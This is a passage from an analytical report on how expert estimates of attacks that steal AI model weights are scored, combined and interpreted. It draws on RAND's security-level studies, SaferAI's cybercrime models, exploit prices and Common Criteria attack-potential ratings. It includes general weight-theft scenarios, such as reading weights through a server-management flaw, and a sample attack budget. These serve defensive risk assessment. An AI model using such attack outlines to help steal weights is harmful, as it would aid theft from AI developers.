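Opinions were also much closer on the first three tiers of attacker than on the top two. This is a problem because the line between SL3 and SL4 depends on attack vectors that are feasible only for the top two. The table lists nine such vectors, although RAND counts eight in its text, perhaps because it leaves out military takeover, which is feasible only for OC5. Seven of the nine are in the categories where opinions varied widely. The evidence is therefore weakest for the step from SL3 to SL4, which leading AI companies now face.

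The table doesn't show how much the experts disagreed, because it contains a single number for each vector and tier. Side-channel attacks scored a 3 for top-priority state operations. Ten experts who all thought the chance was 50 percent would produce that score, but so would five who said 10 percent and five who said 90. A company could plan for roughly even odds in the first case, but in the second it would do better to find out why the experts disagreed.

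### Yes-or-no votes in the 2026 study

RAND's second study, published in July 2026, applied the same framework to know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors and kept the five attacker tiers. Two weeks before a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, they sent participants worksheets asking how feasible each attack was and how well various protections would work. Ten experts attended the workshop and ten contributed separately. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

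The report describes the scoring in two different ways. According to the methods chapter, experts rated each vector's feasibility "on a binary scale", and the researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. According to the next chapter, experts rated feasibility from 1 to 5, following the method of the 2024 study. Neither the methods chapter nor the methods appendix gives a formula for the conversion. The report refers readers to Appendix D for the full scores, but that appendix is about dividing secrets among separate teams, and the list of tables includes no table of scores.

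The difference matters because a count of yes votes measures something other than probability. Suppose all 20 experts believe that an attack has a 30 percent chance of success. If they take "feasible" to mean a chance above 10 percent, the vote is 20 to 0 in favor. If they take it to mean above 50 percent, the vote is 0 to 20. A simple way to convert votes to a five-point scale is:

score = 1 + 4 × (share of experts who vote yes)

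This gives a score of 5 in the first case and 1 in the second. The same belief would score 2 on the 2024 scale.

When experts choose their own cutoffs, the vote will fall somewhere in between. If they all believe the chance is 30 percent, the share who vote yes is the share whose cutoff is below 30 percent. That share would roughly match the probability if the cutoffs were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, but there is no reason to expect an even spread, especially among people who work in the same field.

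The vote also depends on who is on the panel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted whether advanced physical protections, such as soundproofing and shielded facilities, were necessary or worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential. If a panel split strictly by profession on such a question, twelve intelligence veterans and eight cybersecurity specialists would produce a 60 percent yes vote, and the reverse mix would produce 40 percent.

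It is therefore hard to compare the two studies. In 2024, all three vectors that involve tampering with the software or equipment a company gets from others scored a 1 for amateurs. In 2026, attacks through the software supply chain "scored highly across all capability levels", amateurs included. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this to AI developers' heavy use of open-source software, which attackers can tamper with cheaply. The scores could also have risen because the target changed from weights to know-how, which is spread across many more computers. But if the scores came from votes, the scoring method could also explain the change, because experts who thought an amateur had a 15 percent chance would have given a 1 in 2024 but could have voted yes in 2026.

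The researchers also used the ratings to calculate "gap scores", which compare how capable the experts thought the attackers were with how effective they thought the protections were. A large gap suggested that a security level was too weak or too strong, so the researchers adjusted it. A gap of zero can be misleading if both sides come from yes-or-no votes. Suppose all 20 experts think that an attack has a 30 percent chance of success, and that a protection would cut this to 15 percent. If they call the attack feasible and the protection effective, both votes are unanimous and the gap is zero, even though about one attack in seven would still succeed.

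Yes-or-no questions are still useful, but the votes are hard to interpret without a cutoff. People can answer such questions quickly, which helps because 44 vectors and five tiers require 220 ratings for feasibility alone. The votes were also only one input, alongside the discussions, interviews and later comments on the draft. The 2024 rule for assigning protections requires only a yes-or-no answer for each vector and tier, so asking "Is the chance of success more than 20 percent?" would have been enough.

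### Scores or probabilities

Each of the 2024 scores from 1 to 5 corresponds to a range of probabilities. The ranges are equally wide, and much narrower than NIST's "moderate" range. This makes the scores less open to the usual objection to 1-to-5 scales, which is that they are ordinal and show order but not distance. On such a scale, a 4 is more than a 2 but not necessarily twice as much, and averages have no clear meaning.

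Even so, the ranges lose information. A 39 percent chance and a 41 percent chance get different scores, while 41 percent and 59 percent get the same one. This can change which attacks count as feasible. If three experts estimate chances of 19, 19 and 39 percent, their scores are 1, 1 and 2. The average score is 1.3, which rounds down to 1. The average of their probabilities is about 26 percent, which would score 2. Under the above-1 rule, a company would need a protection only if the researchers averaged the probabilities instead of the scores.

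Errors also grow when a plan has several steps. If two independent steps each have a score of 4, the chance of completing both could be anywhere from 36 to 64 percent, which covers parts of three ranges. With three such steps, it could be anywhere from about 22 to 51 percent. (This assumes that each score covers only its own step, which isn't true of the 2024 scores.)

The lowest score causes the most trouble because a 1 covers both a one-in-a-million chance and a one-in-six chance. For something a company can lose only once, that difference matters more than the difference between a 4 and a 5. Military takeover scored a 1 for standard state operations, and that score alone isn't enough to tell whether a company should ignore the possibility or prepare for it.

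The best argument for scores is that experts can provide them. Some of the 2024 experts answered in words or ranges even when asked only for a number from 1 to 5. Asking for exact percentages for 190 combinations would probably have produced fewer answers, many of them guesses. An expert who can't say whether an attack has a 30 or 35 percent chance of success may still be confident that the chance is below 40 percent.

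This is a good reason to use scores that correspond to stated ranges. A scale from "low" to "high" without stated ranges is as easy to answer but much harder to interpret. Organizers can also ask for more detail only where it would affect a decision. In the 2024 study, asking for a percentage in a follow-up question would have been most useful for vectors near the 20 percent cutoff, where a small change in the estimate could move a protection from one security level to another.

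## Probability of success per attempt, per operation and per year

RAND's 2024 scores estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds, but the directors of an AI company are more likely to ask whether anyone will steal the weights this year. Readers learn little from an expert's estimate of 15 percent unless they know whether it is per attempt, per operation or per year.

| Probability | Definition |
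|---|---|
| Per attempt | The chance that a single try at one attack vector works |
| Per operation | The chance that one attacker's whole effort against one target ends with a working copy of the weights |
| Per year | The chance that at least one operation, by any attacker, ends that way within twelve months |

### From one email to one year

Take the criminal group that sends deceptive emails to 40 employees, and suppose each email has a 3 percent chance of producing a working password. Each email has a 97 percent chance of failing, so the chance that all 40 fail is 0.97 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 30 percent. The group therefore has about a 70 percent chance of getting at least one password. In general:

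P(at least one success in n tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is the chance that each attempt succeeds. The formula holds only if the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the others.

Suppose a group has a 70 percent chance of getting a password and, once it has one, a 21 percent chance of getting the weights out. The whole operation then has a 0.70 × 0.21, or roughly 15 percent, chance of success. If ten such groups try independently in the same year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80 percent.

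RAND's cutoff is 20 percent, so an attack with a 15 percent chance of success counts as infeasible. RAND told its experts that the combined likelihood is higher when many attempts are likely, but the scores do not include that increase.

The conversion also works backward:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

where P is the chance for the year. If an expert thinks there is an even chance of a theft this year and expects ten independent operations, each one has a chance of just under 7 percent. Someone who calls the theft "a coin toss" and someone who calls each operation "a long shot" may therefore agree completely.

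Adding the probabilities overstates the chance that at least one operation succeeds. Ten operations at 15 percent each add up to 150 percent, which is the expected number of successes, 1.5. The sum is close to the correct answer only when it is small. For ten operations at 1 percent each, the sum is 10 percent and the correct answer is 9.6 percent.

The hardest number to find is n. According to RAND's definition of SL4, the leading institutions can mount standard operations more than 100 times a year, but those are spread over all their targets. An expert who isn't sure how many will be aimed at one AI company can't simply use the average. If there is an even chance of no operations and of 20, the average is ten, which would give an 80 percent chance of a theft. The actual chance is about 48 percent, because half the time there are no operations.

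### Luck and doubt

Two experts might both give an operation a 15 percent chance of success, but for different reasons. A phishing specialist might think the attacker needs luck, because the right employee has to be careless on the right day. A hardware specialist might be 85 percent sure that nobody can open the sealed device guarding the weights, but expect that if a method exists, it will work every time.

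If the attacker runs ten operations using the emails, each has an independent chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 80 percent. For ten operations against the sealed device, that chance is still 15 percent, because either all of them work or none do.

Most real cases are mixtures. If b is the chance that the defense can be broken at all, and s is the chance that each operation succeeds if it can, then:

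P(at least one success in n operations) = b × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

The table applies this to three experts who would all answer "15 percent" if asked about one operation.

| Expert's view | One operation | Ten operations | Next operation, after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable for certain, but each operation needs luck (b = 100%, s = 15%) | 15% | 80% | 15% |
| Perhaps breakable, and then an even chance each time (b = 30%, s = 50%) | 15% | 30% | 9% |
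| Probably unbreakable, but if not, every operation works (b = 15%, s = 100%) | 15% | 15% | 0% |

Risk analysts call the luck "aleatory" uncertainty and the doubt "epistemic" uncertainty. An organizer who collects a single figure from each expert can't tell them apart, so the yearly estimate could be wrong by a factor of five. The organizer can instead ask for b and s separately, or ask what chance the expert would give a second operation if the first had failed and neither side had learned anything from it. The answers to that second question, shown in the last column, would distinguish the three experts.

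The expected number of thefts is 1.5 in all three rows. That average may be all an insurer needs for crimes that cost victims about the same amount each time. But the first theft of model weights causes most of the damage, so it matters a great deal whether 1.5 means that a theft is likely or that there is a small chance of ten thefts.

SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, has tried to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in its work on AI-assisted cybercrime. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between them. The range is meant to show the expert's uncertainty about the average success rate, not how much success varies between attempts. The researchers also put their questions to language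 models playing experts, and the instructions for the models state this distinction explicitly. The four questions for human experts are less explicit, so someone asked for the "lowest plausible value" could reasonably give the success rate against a very well-defended company, even if they were quite sure of the average.

These ranges also affect the yearly figure. Suppose an expert thinks the success rate is equally likely to be 5 percent or 25 percent. If the rate were known to be 15 percent, the average of the two, the chance of at least one success in ten operations would be about 80 percent. With the expert's uncertainty included, it is about 67 percent.

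Operations against one company are rarely independent, since they face the same guards, software and staff. A flaw in the company's login system helps every attacker who finds it. One failure can also lead to others, because a company that discovers an operation may close the route that other operations would have used.

### Multiplying the steps

Most thefts of weights would take several steps, and the attacker has to complete all of them. If a plan has five steps and each has a 60 percent chance of success, the chance of completing the plan is 0.6^5, or about 8 percent. This is correct only if each figure is conditional on the earlier steps, meaning that the expert assumed the attacker had already completed them:

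P(all five) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step 5 | steps 1 to 4)

An expert asked how likely an attacker is to send the weights out of the building may include the difficulty of getting in. For the plan above, an expert who included the earlier steps in every answer would give 60, 36, 22, 13 and 8 percent. The last figure is already the probability that the whole plan succeeds, about one in 13. An organizer who multiplies all five figures gets 0.05 percent, or about one in 2,100.

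Experts can also go wrong by considering each step in isolation. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have a 90 percent chance of success at every step, while the other half are unskilled and have a 30 percent chance. The average across all attackers is 60 percent for each step, and multiplying the five averages gives 8 percent again. But the attackers who get past the first step are mostly skilled, so the correct conditional probabilities rise from 60 percent at the first step to 75, 84, 88 and 89 percent at the later ones. Their product is about 30 percent, nearly four times as high.

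Both of these mistakes make theft look too unlikely, but others make it look too likely. For example, if a break-in at the first step usually sets off an alarm, an expert who ignores the alarm will overestimate the intruder's chance of completing the second.

SaferAI's researchers ask experts to assume only that the previous step succeeded. This is enough if the experts understand that an attacker must have completed all the earlier steps to reach that one.

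### Retries and other routes

An attacker who fails at a step may be able to try again. With two independent tries at each of the five steps, the chance of passing each one rises from 60 to 84 percent, and the chance of completing the plan rises from 8 to 42 percent. With three tries at each step, the chance of completing the plan is 72 percent. If the 60 percent reflects doubt about whether a step can be done at all, retries don't help and the chance of completing the plan stays at 8 percent.

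An expert asked about "the chance of moving from the employee's computer to the company's servers" therefore has to know whether the question means one try or as many as the attacker can make. The difference is small for a single step but grows over a chain of steps.

Alternative methods have a similar effect. Murray and colleagues use three rules to combine methods within a step. The examples assume two independent methods that each have a 60 percent chance of success.

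| Rule | When it applies | Chance of passing the step |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The attacker needs both methods to work | 36% |
| OR | Either method is enough, and the attacker can try both | 84% |
| CHOICE | Either method is enough, but the attacker can try only one | 60% |

CHOICE applies when a failed attempt would end the operation. In the researchers' example, an attacker could sneak data out through disguised network traffic or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but would risk exposure by using both. Two experts who both give each method an independent 60 percent chance of success can still give 60 and 84 percent for the operation if only one of them thinks the attacker could try the second method after the first failed.

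The chance of success also depends on where the attacker has alternatives. If the attacker has two methods for every step, the chance of completing the plan is 42 percent. With two separate five-step routes, it is 15 percent, because switching routes means starting again. If the two routes differ only in their first step, it is 11 percent, because failure at any of the four shared steps stops both.

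The OR rule is especially important for weights because there are many ways to reach them. RAND notes that different kinds of attack can often act as "independent paths", so a poorly guarded extra copy exposes the weights even if everything else is secure. Here "independent" means that blocking one path leaves the others open, not that their chances of success are statistically independent. RAND lists nine categories of attack. If each offered one route with an 8 percent chance of success, and those chances were statistically independent, an attacker who could try all nine would have a 53 percent chance of success, but an expert who considered only the most promising route would estimate 8 percent.

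### What "likely thwart most" could mean

RAND's security levels also describe probabilities, but without numbers. RAND defines SL4 as a system that "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions". "Most" seems to refer to a share of operations and "likely" to the confidence that the system thwarts that share, but people can interpret the sentence in several ways.

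If "most" refers to the share of operations that the system stops, it could mean anything above half. The table shows what different shares would mean for a company that faces ten independent operations in a year.

| Share of operations stopped | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 51% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 65% |
| 99% | 10% |

A company could therefore meet the definition of SL4 and still be almost certain to lose its weights within a year. To keep the yearly risk to 5 percent, its defenses would have to stop about 99.5 percent of operations.

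Someone who pays more attention to "likely" might conclude that there is, say, a 70 percent chance that SL4 defenses work against standard state operations in general. Ten operations would then have about a 30 percent chance of producing at least one theft. If the defenses instead had an independent 70 percent chance of stopping each operation, the chance of at least one theft would be 97 percent.

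"Most" could also refer to attackers. The defenses might always stop four out of five institutions and never stop the fifth. The company's safety would then depend on which institutions want its weights, and the number of operations would hardly matter.

The wording also changes from level to level. The definitions of SL2, SL4 and SL5 refer to "most" operations, but those of SL1 and SL3 don't specify a share. Read literally, SL3 stops a larger share of criminals' operations than SL4 does of states' operations, though RAND may not have intended this. RAND defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most top-priority operations, but elsewhere in the same chapter describes it without qualification as protected from them.

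The vagueness is understandable, because RAND's experts disagreed about whether any system could seriously hinder OC5, and giving a percentage would have implied knowledge that nobody had. But a government that requires SL4 would need to know whether a company must stop the typical operation or go a year without a theft.

### SaferAI's estimates of AI-assisted cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, SaferAI, December 2025) is one of the most detailed attempts so far to quantify every part of an attack. It models nine scenarios in which attackers use AI, including phishing, ransomware and sabotage of power companies. None involves stealing model weights. The closest is a top-priority state operation to steal designs and source code from a weapons manufacturer, but the estimates of AI's effect in that scenario came from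 language models rather than human experts. The study is useful here for its method and for what happened when people tried to answer its questions.

The researchers calculated the expected yearly harm from four factors:

expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × harm per success

The team used human experts for only one scenario. In it, criminal groups of about ten people (OC3 in RAND's terms) break into small and medium-sized businesses, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. The team first estimated each factor for attackers without useful AI, mainly from published data, and had a specialist check the results. The most likely values were ten groups and 200 attempts per group per year. For the nine technical steps that could fail, the estimated chance of success ranged from 50 percent for running malicious code to 90 percent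 for collecting the data.

Multiplying those nine figures gives about a 6 percent chance that an attack works. The researchers also estimated a 30 percent chance that the victim then pays, so an attack has about a 2 percent chance of earning money. A group making 200 independent attacks a year would have a 98 percent chance of at least one payment. Assuming independence is fairly reasonable here because the group attacks many different businesses, but it would be much less reasonable for 200 attacks on one AI company.

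Next, the researchers asked how these figures would change if the attackers had AI systems of various abilities. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part in a modified Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, discuss their answers, and then answer again. Skilled forecasters led the discussion. Each expert made 50 estimates per round, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. The levels came from two sets of test problems, so a typical question was how often attackers would get through a particular step if their AI could solve problems up to a given difficulty.

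The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, than about probabilities. As the hypothetical AI became more capable, disagreement about quantities grew, but disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

This doesn't show that experts know more about probabilities. The researchers note that a probability can't exceed 100 percent, whereas the number of attacks has no upper limit. If a step succeeds 60 percent of the time, AI can make success at most 1.7 times as likely, but it could make attacks ten or 100 times as frequent. Small disagreements about probabilities also compound over a chain of steps. With nine steps, raising the estimate for each from 60 to 70 percent raises the estimate for the whole attack from about 1 percent to 4 percent.

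The width of the experts' ranges was not a reliable guide to who was likely to be wrong. Experts who know how uncertain they are should usually give wider ranges when their answers are far from the group's average. Among the nine experts, the correlation between range width and distance from the average varied from 0.08 to 0.8. This measures consistency with the group rather than accuracy, because the average could itself be wrong. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate for attackers without AI, which suggests that the expert had overlooked that estimate or misunderstood the question.

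### Signs that experts answered different questions

The study's appendix summarizes the experts' arguments without linking them to individual estimates, so some of the differences may be real disagreements about AI. But several look like different interpretations of the question.

It was unclear which average the experts were estimating. Some argued that AI would help the weaker criminal groups and so raise the average success rate, while others replied that any group at this level is already skilled. Another point raised was that weaker groups may carry out fewer attacks. Suppose a strong group succeeds in 80 percent of its 300 attacks and a weak group in 20 percent of its 100. The average per group is 50 percent, but the average per attack is 65 percent. Both are reasonable answers to a question about "the success rate of these attackers".

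When estimating attempts per year, some experts considered how many attacks a group could carry out with AI's help, while others considered how many it would want to carry out, given that more attacks attract more attention. According to the summary, this was hard to take into account. "Feasible" has the same ambiguity, since it can mean either within an attacker's means or likely to happen.

Estimates varied widely for lateral movement, the step in which intruders spread from one computer to others. Experts pointed out that intruders can exploit software flaws or trick employees, and that modest AI might help them trick employees but not exploit flaws. Experts who pictured different methods would give different estimates, and according to the summary, the step is hard to average over. The question also covered every such move in an attack. If each move has a 90 percent chance of success,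 an expert who imagines two moves will say 81 percent, and one who imagines five will say 59 percent.

Some experts gave attackers with the most capable AI a nearly 100 percent chance of success at the final technical step, encrypting the victim's files. They reasoned that intruders who had come this far would already know the victim's systems well. These experts had clearly assumed success in the earlier steps, as the researchers wanted. An expert who forgot this assumption would have given a lower figure, and nobody could have detected the mistake from the number alone.

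The word "attempt" was even harder to interpret in the published statistics that the researchers consulted. One source reported 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. The researchers calculated that this would be about 160,000 a year per criminal, or roughly 500 a day, and suspected that such sources count every phishing email or automated scan. They counted an attempt only when a group tries to exploit a weakness it has already found, which gave about 35 a year per criminal. If each criminal succeeds three or four times a year, the success rate is about 10 percent by the researchers' definition but less than one in 40,000 by the source's count.

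The figure of 35 attempts is itself an estimate, which the researchers got by dividing the number of known successes by an assumed success rate of 10 percent. If the true rate were 5 percent, the same successes would imply 70 attempts. Anyone who changes either the success rate or the number of attempts has to change the other too, or the estimate of total harm will change for no reason.

"Success" also needs a definition. The researchers treated each step as either a success or a failure, though they acknowledge that real attacks can partly succeed. A specialist who reviewed the estimates for data theft remarked that about 60 percent of the files an attacker wanted would often be enough for extortion. But 60 percent of a weight file would usually not be a working model, so an expert with a background in ransomware might overestimate a weight thief's chance of success without noticing.

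### Asking for the total instead

All these difficulties come from dividing one question into many. In a public discussion of the study, a critic argued that it would be better to describe an AI system to the experts and ask them directly how much damage they expect it to cause in a year. Multiplying separate estimates ignores how the factors affect one another. For example, if attacks become very profitable, many more people will attempt them, and if losses become serious, companies will spend more on defense. An expert asked about total damage can take these effects into account.

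The critic also doubted that agreement on narrow questions is worth much. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how to combine the steps. An organizer who picks one formula and multiplies the agreed figures hides that disagreement instead of resolving it.

SaferAI's researchers replied that experts had told them narrow questions were easier to think about. To answer a question about total damage, each expert has to imagine a whole scenario, and the researchers had seen experts interpret even narrow questions differently. Separate estimates also let the researchers see which step experts disagree about and where better defenses would help most. But they said they didn't know whether these advantages remain when the estimates are combined, and they had not compared the two approaches.

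Murray and colleagues make some of the critic's points themselves in their methodology paper. They warn that any list of steps will leave out some ways an attack could succeed, which an expert judging the overall result might have allowed for. Experts may also imagine a different method at each step, so the combined figure describes an attack nobody would carry out.

For weight theft, the critic is probably right about the yearly figure, because it depends heavily on how attackers and companies respond to each other, and a chain of fixed probabilities can't capture that. Estimating each step is more useful for judging a single operation, since a company can't work out what to fix from "25 percent" alone.

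Organizers can ask for the probability of each step and of the whole operation, and SaferAI's researchers would like to do so in future work. Suppose an expert gives each of five steps a 60 percent chance but gives the whole operation 25 percent, when multiplying the steps yields only about 8 percent. The expert may be allowing for retries or for a route that isn't on the list, or may not have assumed that earlier steps succeeded when estimating later ones. One follow-up question would usually be enough to find out which.

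## Cost and the other resources an attack needs

Attackers can often improve their chance of success by putting in more work or money. A criminal group that sends 40 deceptive emails is more likely to get a password than one that sends five, but it also does more work. Many security specialists therefore describe feasibility as a cost. RAND calls this a common method and gives the example of an estimated $500,000 to buy or develop a way to run code on someone's computer through the Chrome browser.

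The cost of an attack here means the least that a given attacker must spend to reach a stated chance of success. Experts often leave out the chance of success.

### Why a cost needs a chance of success

Suppose each theft attempt costs $50,000 and has an independent 10 percent chance of working. The attacker's budget then depends on how confident it wants to be of success.

| Chance of at least one success | Attempts needed | Budget needed |
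|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | $50,000 |
| 50% | 7 | $350,000 |
| 90% | 22 | $1.1 million |
| 99% | 44 | $2.2 million |

One expert could say that the theft costs $50,000 and another that it costs $2.2 million, even though they agree about every attempt.

"Cost" could also mean either the money an attacker needs to have or the money it will probably spend. An attacker with $1.1 million has a 90 percent chance of success and, if it stops after the first success, will spend about $450,000 on average. An attacker with only $450,000 can pay for nine attempts, which give it a 61 percent chance.

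If the 10 percent reflects doubt about whether anyone can break the defense at all, more attempts won't help, and no budget is large enough to reach a 50 percent chance by this method. An expert who has to name a figure anyway may write down an enormous one, or give the price of another method, such as a bribe, without saying so.

### Total cost and marginal cost

RAND warns that estimates like the $500,000 one can mislead when the attacker is a state. States routinely develop tools and reuse them, so another operation costs them much less than it would cost an attacker starting from scratch.

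Suppose an intelligence agency spends $2 million on a tool for breaking into a widely used type of server, and each operation then costs $30,000 in staff time and rented computers. If F is the cost of the tool, c is the running cost and n is the number of operations, then:

total cost = F + n × c

average cost per operation = F / n + c

marginal cost = c

If the agency uses the tool in 20 operations, the average cost per operation is $130,000, which includes a $100,000 share of the tool's $2 million cost. The marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more operation for an attacker who already has the tool, is $30,000. An expert who imagines a new criminal group would put the cost of a single operation at $2.03 million, about 68 times the marginal cost.

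The marginal cost matters most when the agency decides whether to attack an AI company, because it has already spent the $2 million and can't get it back. But if a victim discovers the break-in and the manufacturer fixes the flaw, the agency can't use the tool on anyone else. If the chance of this were 5 percent per operation, the tool would last 20 operations on average, and the expected loss from each use would be 5 percent of $2 million, or $100,000. Against a very watchful company, the chance might be 25 percent and the expected loss $500,000. The agency might then prefer to save the tool for easier targets, even though the operation itself costs only $30,000.

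The marginal cost also stays low only while the agency has staff to spare. If its specialists are busy, it has to hire more or abandon another operation, and an expert outside the agency is unlikely to know which.

### What exploit prices show

The best public evidence about costs comes from the market for exploits, programs or techniques that take advantage of software flaws. Brokers buy exploits for flaws the software's maker doesn't know about and, according to 9to5Mac, resell them mostly to government agencies and their contractors. ForkLog reports that one broker, Crowdfense, offers up to $7 million for a way into iPhones and up to $5 million for a way into Android phones. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, raised its top offer for either from $200,000 to $20 million, according to SecurityWeek.

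These are advertised prices, and nobody has to sell at them. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) sorts price evidence into eight grades and accepts only the top four as confirmed sales. Brokers' price lists are grade six, and asking prices on criminal forums are grade seven. One confirmed price is the $900,000 that the security firm Azimuth received for getting into the iPhone of a gunman in the 2015 San Bernardino attack.

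A recent criminal case shows how widely figures for the same tools can vary. Peter Williams was an executive at L3Harris, a US defense contractor that develops exploits for the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025, he stole eight exploit components and sold them to Operation Zero. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a US attorney who put the sale at up to $4 million, and reports an estimated loss to L3Harris of $35 million. Dataconomy reports that Williams received $1.3 million.

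A component was therefore worth about $160,000, $500,000 or $4.4 million, depending on which figure is used. Williams could sell cheaply because L3Harris had paid for the development. The company's loss may include lost future sales, so it isn't a good measure of what the tools cost to make. All three figures are far below the $20 million offer, but that offer was for a full chain of exploits that takes over a phone, and a component is only part of a chain.

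*What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) explains this confusion by distinguishing a flaw, a working piece of an exploit, a full chain and actual access to a target, each of which has a different price. Only access brings a thief closer to the weights. Also, most of the prices above are for attacks on phones, whereas a weight thief would more likely need to get into servers, work computers or cloud accounts.

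Even the correct price for the right exploit leaves out much of what an operation needs. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Someone still has to get the cable to an employee with access to the weights, and a team has to use the connection before anyone notices it.

In a hypothetical budget, an attacker buys an exploit for $500,000 and pays six specialists $20,000 a month each for four months, or $480,000. It also spends $70,000 on rented servers and $200,000 on a contractor who knows which machines hold the weights. The total is $1.25 million, of which the exploit is 40 percent. An expert who quotes only the exploit's market price would understate the total by more than half. But the same price could far overstate what the operation would cost an agency that found the flaw itself and already employs the specialists.

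### What an attack costs and what an attacker would pay

Experts who agree about the cost of an attack can still disagree about whether it is feasible, because feasibility also depends on the attacker's resources and on how much the weights are worth to the attacker. The table shows three invented attackers. The last column is half of what each attacker thinks the weights are worth, because the operation has a 50 percent chance of success. This figure leaves out the risk of punishment.

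| Attacker | Cost of a 50% chance | Most it could spend | Most it would spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gang with a buyer offering $20 million | $5 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| Large gang with a buyer offering $4 million | $5 million | $8 million | $2 million |
| State agency that would otherwise spend $78 million on training a model | $500,000 | $300 million | $39 million |

The small gang wants to carry out the operation but can't afford it, while the large gang can afford it but would lose money on average. An expert asked only "Is it feasible?" might say no for both gangs, and the organizer would not learn that the reasons differ. Both gangs would go ahead if the cost fell to $900,000, but only the large gang would if a richer buyer appeared instead.

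RAND's scores include this comparison because the attacker's willingness is one of the three conditions they combine. Two experts could therefore agree on the cost but give different scores if they have different buyers in mind.

The organizer can avoid this by asking separately for the cost, the attacker's budget and the value of the weights to the attacker.

### Attack potential: five resources in one total

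Money is also a poor measure of some resources. A thief may need a floor plan that only four people have seen, or three weeks alone with a machine, and neither has a market price. Product testers account for such resources with a method from the Common Criteria, an international system in which laboratories test the security of products such as smart cards and issue certificates through national authorities.

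The testers estimate an attack's "attack potential", which is the effort needed to develop the attack and carry it out. They give points for five factors and add them up. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) contains this scale:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to two weeks and 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
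| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none, which means the attack can't work |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialized 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

A total of up to 9 points is "Basic", 10 to 13 is "Enhanced-Basic", 14 to 19 is "Moderate", 20 to 24 is "High", and 25 or more is "Beyond High". These labels describe the attacker needed, so "High" means the attack is hard.

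Most of the levels have definitions. "Restricted" knowledge is what a developer shares with other firms under a confidentiality agreement, while only a few individuals have "critical" knowledge. "Moderate" opportunity means the attacker needs access for less than a month. "Multiple experts" means experts in clearly different fields, such as hardware and cryptography.

The international standard ISO/IEC 18045 contains the same method. According to Common Criteria's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024), the 2022 versions of the two documents do not differ in content. ISO/IEC published a new edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), in May, but Combitech's *Current certifications* lists certificates numbered 2026 that still use the 2022 method.

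### Rating an attack on a weight server

Suppose an attacker finds a flaw in the small built-in computer that administrators use to control a server remotely, and uses the flaw to read an AI model's weights from the server's memory. The table shows ratings for the effort needed to develop this attack and use it once, and for the effort needed to use it again on another company with the same type of server.

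| Factor | First use | Points | Later use | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Two months | 7 | One week | 1 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Restricted | 3 | Restricted | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate | 4 | Moderate | 4 |
| Equipment | Specialized | 4 | Specialized | 4 |
| Total | High | 24 | Moderate | 15 |

The drop from 24 to 15 points is the difference between total and marginal cost. Two experts could differ by nine points if they rate "the attack" without agreeing on which use of it they mean.

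They could also disagree about the equipment. The Common Criteria define standard equipment as "readily available to the attacker", so one expert might give 0 points to a tool the attacker already owns. That would lower the total for later use to 11, or "Enhanced-Basic". The total for the first use would rise to 27, or "Beyond High", if it took three months instead of two.

In draft guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, called *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), testers score two kinds of effort separately. "Identification" means creating the attack and showing that it works, and "exploitation" means a different attacker repeating it by following written instructions. An expert's skill, for example, is worth 2 points for identification and 3 for exploitation.

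But the testers then add the two sets together, so an attack that is very hard to invent and easy to repeat can have the same total as one that is moderately hard to invent and to repeat. The first is much more worrying for a company whose attackers share tools, and the company needs the separate figures to tell the two attacks apart.

### Attack feasibility ratings for vehicles

Carmakers use a similar method under the name "attack feasibility". ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, has four feasibility ratings. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) summarizes them by the effort an attack takes: "high" means low effort, "medium" means medium effort, "low" means high effort and "very low" means very high effort. Analysts can use the five Common Criteria factors to work out the effort.

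The scale runs in the opposite direction from attack potential. A smart-card tester rates a difficult attack "High", while a car engineer rates an easy one "high". If both joined a panel on weight theft and kept their usual terms, they could give the same answer and mean opposite things.

The rating measures how much effort an attack takes and is explicitly not a probability. *Attack Feasibility*, by the software company itemis, explains that attackers "don't roll dice" but choose the path that takes the least effort. This is a sensible way to decide which weakness to fix first, because a carmaker gains little by closing a route that takes six months if another takes a day.

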